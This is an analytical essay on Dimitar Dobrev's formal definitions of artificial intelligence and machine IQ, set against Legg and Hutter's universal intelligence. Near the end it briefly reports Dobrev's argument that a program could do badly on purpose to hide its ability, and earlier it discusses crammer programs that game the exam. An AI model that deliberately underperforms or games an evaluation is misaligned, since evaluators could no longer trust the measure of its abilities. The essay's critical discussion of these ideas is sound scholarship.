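Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper defends the limit against a different complaint, that the real universe does not limit rewards. They reply that the universe has no rewards, and that something has to interpret its state as good or bad, as pain does in humans. They say a more accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, and the limit would belong to that system, which they include in the environment for simplicity. This reasonably answers the complaint about realism, but it does not help an agent that learns too late. They add that discounting would be an easy way to enforce the limit, but discounting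 would again make early rewards count most.

### Discounting and other parameters

Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Standard discounting multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γⁱ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 at ten steps away and 0.004 at a hundred. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Dobrev objects that γ merely replaces the lifespan in his definition with another parameter, and that it gives most weight to the start of the agent's life, before it has learned anything.

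He is right, and Legg and Hutter made the first point themselves in 2006, writing that discounting had "simply expressed this weighting as a parameter". They limited total reward to avoid discounting. Dobrev acknowledges this but thinks the limit is worse than discounting. His 2018 paper *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* describes the finite life in his definition as a discount factor that equals one until the end of life and zero afterwards, so he too uses a kind of discounting.

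Dobrev makes the same complaint about complexity. He says that where he chose a maximum size of 20, Legg and Hutter chose a factor of 1/2 per bit, which makes the average complexity of a world 2. That figure applies only to his repaired version of their sum, which first averages the results for all worlds of complexity n and then multiplies by 2⁻ⁿ. With prefix-free programs, the weights add up to no more than 1 but shrink so slowly that the average complexity is infinite. Legg and Hutter's remaining choice is the reference machine. They concede that changing it can change which of two agents ranks higher, and that they have no elegant solution.

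Dobrev considered removing the parameters from his IQ measure by letting the lifespan and the complexity of the worlds grow without limit. He decided against it because programs that take practically forever to learn would then rank among the most intelligent. A definition has to settle how quickly an agent must learn. Dobrev sets this explicitly with the number 100, whereas in universal intelligence it depends on when the simplest environments give rewards.

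### Does a strategy have a memory?

Dobrev also objects that Legg and Hutter define the agent as a strategy rather than a program. A strategy, he says, has no internal states and therefore no memory. If you decide to get a beer from the fridge, then ten seconds later, on your way there, you need memory to know whether you wanted beer or milk. A record of everything you have seen and done does not contain the answer, because the decision was private.

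If a program is deterministic, anyone who has it and the full history can rerun it on the same observations and recover its internal state, including the decision to get a beer. A strategy can therefore do whatever the program does. If the program chose by privately tossing a coin, the strategy can toss a coin at the fridge door instead, and it will still take beer half the time and milk half the time.

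Dobrev adds that consulting an entire life at every step would be absurd. That is a good reason not to build a robot this way, but neither definition deals with efficiency. By 2018 he had changed his mind and defined AI as a strategy, partly because he found it confusing to have two programs, the AI and the world, playing against each other. His remaining reservation, the reverse of his earlier one, was that a strategy "remembers everything", while a real device may forget.

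### Who came first

In 2013 Dobrev described Legg and Hutter's 2006 paper as an attempt to generalise his own definitions, and complained that they had failed to cite "the Bulgarian primary source". Neither that paper nor their long article of 2007 cites him, but the dates do not support his claim that they were generalising his work. New Scientist reported on Legg and Hutter's poster on 13 August 2005, two months before Dobrev finished his formal version. His one-sentence definition is older than the poster, but Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* dates from April 2000, seven months before Dobrev's magazine article. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI.

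Dobrev (2022), in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition*, apologises to both men for an "unfair allegation". He writes that when he read Hutter's 2000 paper carefully, he realised that Hutter had published the main concepts well before him. He now credits the first definition of this kind to José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, in a 1998 conference paper, and says that Hutter substantially improved it. He had already apologised in 2018 for not citing the 1998 paper in 2005.

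Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's C-Test consists of letter sequences graded by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. An easy one is a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g, because one series running forwards (a, c, e, g) alternates with one running backwards (a, z, y, x). Legg and Hutter report that people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. Their main criticism, like Dobrev's, is that the test-taker only predicts and cannot act on its surroundings. Dobrev calls such a program an observer and thinks it solves half the problem, because it has to understand the world but never has to plan.

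Before Dobrev, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had proposed a formal test of intelligence based on complexity, and Hutter had extended the idea to agents that act. Dobrev seems to have reached similar ideas independently. In 2005 he added a finite version, in which the agent has a short life and must reach a pass mark.

Some accounts place Dobrev's definition in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. The June 2007 version lists 71 definitions, 18 of them by AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, but none by Dobrev. The survey of definitions and tests in *Universal Intelligence* does not include him either. Legg and Hutter kept adding entries to an online version of the collection, *Definitions of Intelligence*, so they could have added his definition later.

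## Later versions, 2018 to 2025

In *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Dobrev returns to his IQ measure and sets aside the question of how to build AI. He compares the test to a university entrance exam in which every candidate gets the same problems. A university can admit its best 100 candidates, but there are infinitely many programs, so he needs a pass mark, which he keeps at 0.7.

### A thousand lives

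The exam runs a program once in each of 1,000 fixed worlds, for up to 1,000 games per world. The worlds are deterministic Turing machines with up to 1,000 states, compared with a limit of 20 in 2005. Their instructions are still random, but Dobrev gave the machines several tapes and reusable subprograms because he thought a machine with one tape, jumping from instruction to instruction, made an illogical world. Separate tapes can hold separate facts, which might help a program that learns piece by piece.

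Dobrev also changed what happens when a machine gets stuck. In 2005, the machine was forced to restart, which he now compares to switching off a PC by pulling the plug. In the new version, the examiner returns the machine to its state before the move and tells the program that the move was incorrect. The program then has to try another.

If every possible move is incorrect, the program has reached a dead end and its life is over. All the games it has not yet played count as losses, so it gains nothing by ending its life early. If only completed games counted, a program that won its first ten games and then predicted nothing but defeats could keep a perfect score by entering a dead end. Under this rule it would score 10/1,000, or 0.01.

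In 2000, Dobrev had excluded dead ends, which are fatal errors. He now says they are not really a problem, because a few ruined lives hardly change an average over many. A program that hit a dead end immediately in ten of the 1,000 worlds would lower its average by at most 0.01.

The exam also penalises stalling. After 1,000 moves without a result the program gets a draw, and after another 1,000 it gets a loss. Since dead ends and stalling can only lower the score, Dobrev expects random play to score less than 1/2.

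### Global and Local IQ

A program's Global IQ is its average success over all the worlds the examiner might select, weighted by the probability of selecting each one. Nobody can calculate the Global IQ in practice because there are too many worlds. The program's Local IQ is its average success in the 1,000 worlds of the exam, which a computer can calculate exactly. Dobrev defines AI as any strategy with a Local IQ above 0.7.

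The preprint describes Local IQ as the average of 1,000 results, but its formula mistakenly leaves out the division by 1,000. Taken literally, the formula would let a program pass with 701 victories in a million games.

The examiner makes each new world by changing a few states of the previous one, so neighbouring worlds share most of their instructions. Dobrev argues that the changed states lead the machine into different parts of the table. If the worlds were independent samples, the standard error of a Local IQ would be at most about 0.016, but it could be larger if the worlds still resemble each other.

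A crammer can have a high Local IQ and a low Global IQ. When a very high score looks suspicious, Dobrev tests the program on the next 1,000 worlds. A program that scores 0.95 on the first set and 0.5 on the second has evidently crammed.

This works against a crammer that has memorised the first set, but not against one that stores the recipe for the worlds. The recipe is short because it needs only a program and a list of 1,000 seeds, the starting values that determine a pseudorandom number generator's output. A crammer that contained the recipe could also generate the next thousand worlds, unless the examiner used secret seeds.

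### Throwing worlds away

Many random machines produce worlds in which a program always wins or always loses, whatever it does. Dobrev discards these worlds because they can't be used to evaluate the program. The examiner decides whether a world is interesting by letting a random player live one life in it. The player must win and lose at least once each, avoid dead ends, and have no more than ten results imposed for stalling.

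Dobrev estimates that as few as 2 or 3 worlds in 1,000 may be interesting, so the examiner might have to generate up to half a million worlds to fill the exam. He does not consider what that proportion would mean for the 2005 test, which kept every world, so the calculation that follows is not his.

Suppose that a program's actions affect the results in only a share *f* of the worlds. In the rest, all programs get the same score, and by symmetry these scores average 1/2. Even a program that won every game in the responsive worlds could score no more than

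f × 1 + (1 − f) × 1/2 = 1/2 + f/2.

A score of 0.7 is therefore possible only if *f* is at least 0.4, and the score of 0.8 that Dobrev guesses TD5 would get is possible only if *f* is at least 0.6. If *f* were 0.003, the maximum score would be 0.5015 and no program would qualify as AI.

The estimate of 2 or 3 in 1,000 shows that the 2005 threshold of 0.7 depended on an assumption about the worlds that Dobrev had not checked. It does not show that the threshold was out of reach, because it comes from a different set of machines. It also measures something different, since a world may respond to a program's actions and still fail the filter because a random player never wins there.

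Discarding worlds raises the possible score, but it removes some worlds that require skill and keeps some that do not. It removes tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where a random player never wins, and would usually remove a combination lock with a billion settings. It keeps a world where victories and losses alternate regardless of what the program does.

### An exam without candidates

Dobrev thought his description was detailed enough for a student to program the exam as a course project. But he had no AI candidates to take it, and the paper gives no scores, not even for random play. The list of works on his project page runs to April 2026, and none of the titles mentions exam scores.

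The pass mark also remains unsettled. Dobrev says he would change it if it proved much higher or lower than a human's IQ. To check this, he would have to give people the test, but he says it is unsuitable for them because they would need training and written notes to find the patterns.

Even a reliable exam could underestimate a program that does badly on purpose. In the conference talk *True AI Should Be a Loser, Not a Winner*, Dobrev (2026) argues that one can be smart without showing it. All his definitions are based on a program's actions, so such a program would not count as AI under any of them.

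### Close to the best policy

Dobrev left the IQ paper out of his doctoral thesis, partly because that paper fixed the length of life and the complexity of the worlds. The thesis uses a definition he posted in 2022 and published in revised form in June 2025. This definition describes AI as "a computable policy which is sufficiently proximal to the best performing policy", and it drops the human standard and the pass mark of 0.7.

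To define the best policy, Dobrev first has to rank lives. A good symbol is worth 1, a bad one −1 and any other 0, and success is again the long-run average. This alone would bring back the trouble with TD2, so he gives each life a grade, which is a sequence:

success, first reward, second reward, third reward, ...

He compares two grades at the first place where they differ. In the lever box, a program that repeats pull, wait, pull gets its first sweet after two actions. Its grade is 1/3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and so on. A second program that waits one step before starting the same pattern has the grade 1/3, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and so on. The averages are equal, but the first program is better because its first sweet comes earlier.

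Dobrev and his students wrote a chess program that looked three moves ahead and had no preference for faster wins. It stayed three moves from victory instead of finishing the game. A grade solves this problem but favors early rewards too strongly. If two lives have the same long-run average, one that starts with a sweet and then a hundred shocks ranks above one that starts with a hundred and one blanks. Dobrev calls this "maximum greed". In the 2025 version he suggests comparing total rewards when two paths lead to the same state, and taking the shorter path only if the totals are equal, but he does not include this rule in the definition.

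The best policy also depends on expectations about the world. For each size *k*, Dobrev takes all the Turing machines of that size that fit the program's history, gives them equal weight and looks for the action with the best average grade. He then lets *k* grow without limit. At any fixed size, simpler worlds count more, as in 2005, but he does not prove that this remains true as *k* grows.

### How close is close enough?

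The best policy is uncomputable, so AI only has to come close to it. Dobrev measures the distance between two policies by subtracting one expected grade from the other, entry by entry. The difference in success counts fully, the difference in the first reward counts half, the next a quarter, and so on. The running total must always stay between −ε and ε, where ε is the tolerance.

This is discounting with a factor of 0.5. In the same paper, Dobrev rejects a fixed discount factor for the best policy because it makes the agent too greedy. He uses one here because he wants policies to count as close if they behave alike for a long time.

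The lever box shows how the measure works. If it were the only possible world, these would be the distances from the best policy.

| Program | Long-run average | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats pull, wait, pull from the start | 1/3 | 0 |
| Waits one step, then does the same | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Waits a billion steps, then does the same | 1/3 | 0.29 |
| Plays perfectly for 21 steps, waits a billion, then resumes | 1/3 | less than 0.000001 |
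| Always waits | 0 | 0.62 |

The measure depends mostly on the long-run average and roughly the first ten rewards, and very little on the steps in between, when a program learns. A delay of a billion steps at the start is hardly worse than a delay of one step, and the same delay after 21 good steps makes almost no difference. Programs that take practically forever to learn can therefore come close to the best policy, as they could in Dobrev's earlier versions with endless lives.

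Dobrev does not say how large ε may be. With a tolerance of 0.3, the program that begins by waiting a billion steps would qualify, while at 0.2 a single wasted step would disqualify a program. He admits in the summary of his thesis that "sufficiently proximal" is not a formal concept, though he can state formally that a family of programs comes as close as anyone likes.

### A program in two steps

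Dobrev describes a family of programs. Each program first searches for the smallest machines that reproduce its whole history, allowing a machine of size *k* at most 1,000 × *k* small steps per move. It keeps all the machines of the smallest size that works as its models. It then looks *h* steps ahead in every model, tries every possible action and chooses one with the best expected grade. It ignores differences in expected grade below a tolerance of 1/√*h* (0.1 for *h* = 100), because a slightly longer view could reverse them.

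This is TD6 with several models in place of one. Dobrev believes that the program approaches the best policy as *h* grows, but says he cannot prove it. He reasons that the smallest model will eventually become as complex as the real world. But that concerns the distant future, and the measure of distance gives extra weight to the first few rewards. At the start of life, the program uses only the smallest machines, whereas the best policy also uses larger ones. Looking further ahead with the same few models does not remove this difference, so the claim is doubtful as it stands.

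Dobrev acknowledges that the program would need an infinitely fast computer or an extremely simple world. He now describes his one-sentence definition from 2000 as a simplified version of one that the AI researcher Pei Wang gave in 1995. Wang defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that standard, a program that needs unlimited computing power is not intelligent. Dobrev's version does not exclude such a program because it omits the requirement to work with limited resources.

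### Does the description language matter?

The definition depends on a language for describing worlds. Dobrev considers three. One describes deterministic machines, another adds randomness, and a third adds other agents, who may be friends, foes or random players. He claims that all three lead to the same definition of AI, and that any other language would too. He cannot prove this and suspects that nobody can, and he compares the claim's status to that of Church's thesis.

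A small change to his first language produces a counterexample. The change adds a number from 1 to 100 to every description. If the number is 1, the description means what it meant before. If it is any other number, the description refers to a world that behaves the same while the device keeps pulling the lever, but sends bad symbols forever once the device waits. The new language covers the same worlds as the old one, because a machine can generate the altered versions too, but it gives them different weights.

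A device that has always pulled cannot tell a trapped world from an ordinary one, and 99 in 100 of its models have the trap. The most it can expect from waiting is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98. In the original lever box, constant pulling brings a shock every third step, an average of −1/3. A device that has learned this will keep pulling, because −1/3 is better than −0.98. Under the old language, the best policy would risk waiting and could earn 1/3.

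Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter published a general result of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy that keeps earning some reward, because AIXI expects endless punishment if it deviates. Dobrev quotes Hutter's older remark that AIXI depends "slightly" on the choice of machine, but does not cite the 2015 result.

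Dobrev's claim is false as a statement about every language, though it might still hold for the three he discusses. To exclude languages full of traps as unreasonable, he would have to say which languages are reasonable. According to the summary of his thesis, the thesis gives examples without saying what a language for describing worlds is.

Dobrev's claim that the language affects efficiency is better supported. An example is the plan "I will wait for the bus until it comes". If each step lasts one second and there are two possible actions, a ten-minute wait has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions, or about 10¹⁸⁰. A language that can describe the whole wait as one large step avoids searching through them. The second part of his thesis develops such a language for a chess world in which the player sees one square at a time. It describes particular worlds, and he says that a formal language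 suitable for any world has yet to be developed.

### Current AI

Dobrev defended the thesis in July 2024. Its summary concludes that AI, by which he means general AI, is "around the corner". He calls systems built for particular tasks fake AI and compares them to the glass stones that people in the nineteenth century called artificial diamonds. He calls the results of neural networks astonishing but says a lack of memory limits them. He acknowledges that none of the five main mathematical statements in the part on defining AI has a proof.

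In the 2025 paper, Dobrev writes that ChatGPT is "just one very small step away" from general intelligence. The missing step, he says, is a description of the hidden state of the world, the part that the program cannot currently see. He also says that a neural network cannot reason in several steps, and that ChatGPT does so only with the help of algorithms written by programmers. This claim was already out of date, because by then language models were writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answered.

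Dobrev's point about memory is right for a network that receives only the latest symbol, since such a network could never get a sweet from the lever box. But a chatbot receives the earlier conversation, up to some limit, along with each new message. If that record includes its last action, the chatbot can determine whether the box is idle or loaded. Dobrev's definition treats AI as a policy that chooses an action from the history so far, so a network that receives the history has the kind of memory that matters to him.

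ARC-AGI-3, a test released by the ARC Prize Foundation in 2026, resembles the exam Dobrev had in mind, though he does not make the comparison himself and his 2025 paper does not mention the test. People and AI systems play small, unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal, much like the players of World 2. The test compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number human players needed, whereas Dobrev's standard was an abstract human being. The foundation keeps some games secret, which makes it harder to prepare for them in advance. But people designed the games for people to solve, so a program that masters them might still fail in a world made from a random Turing machine.
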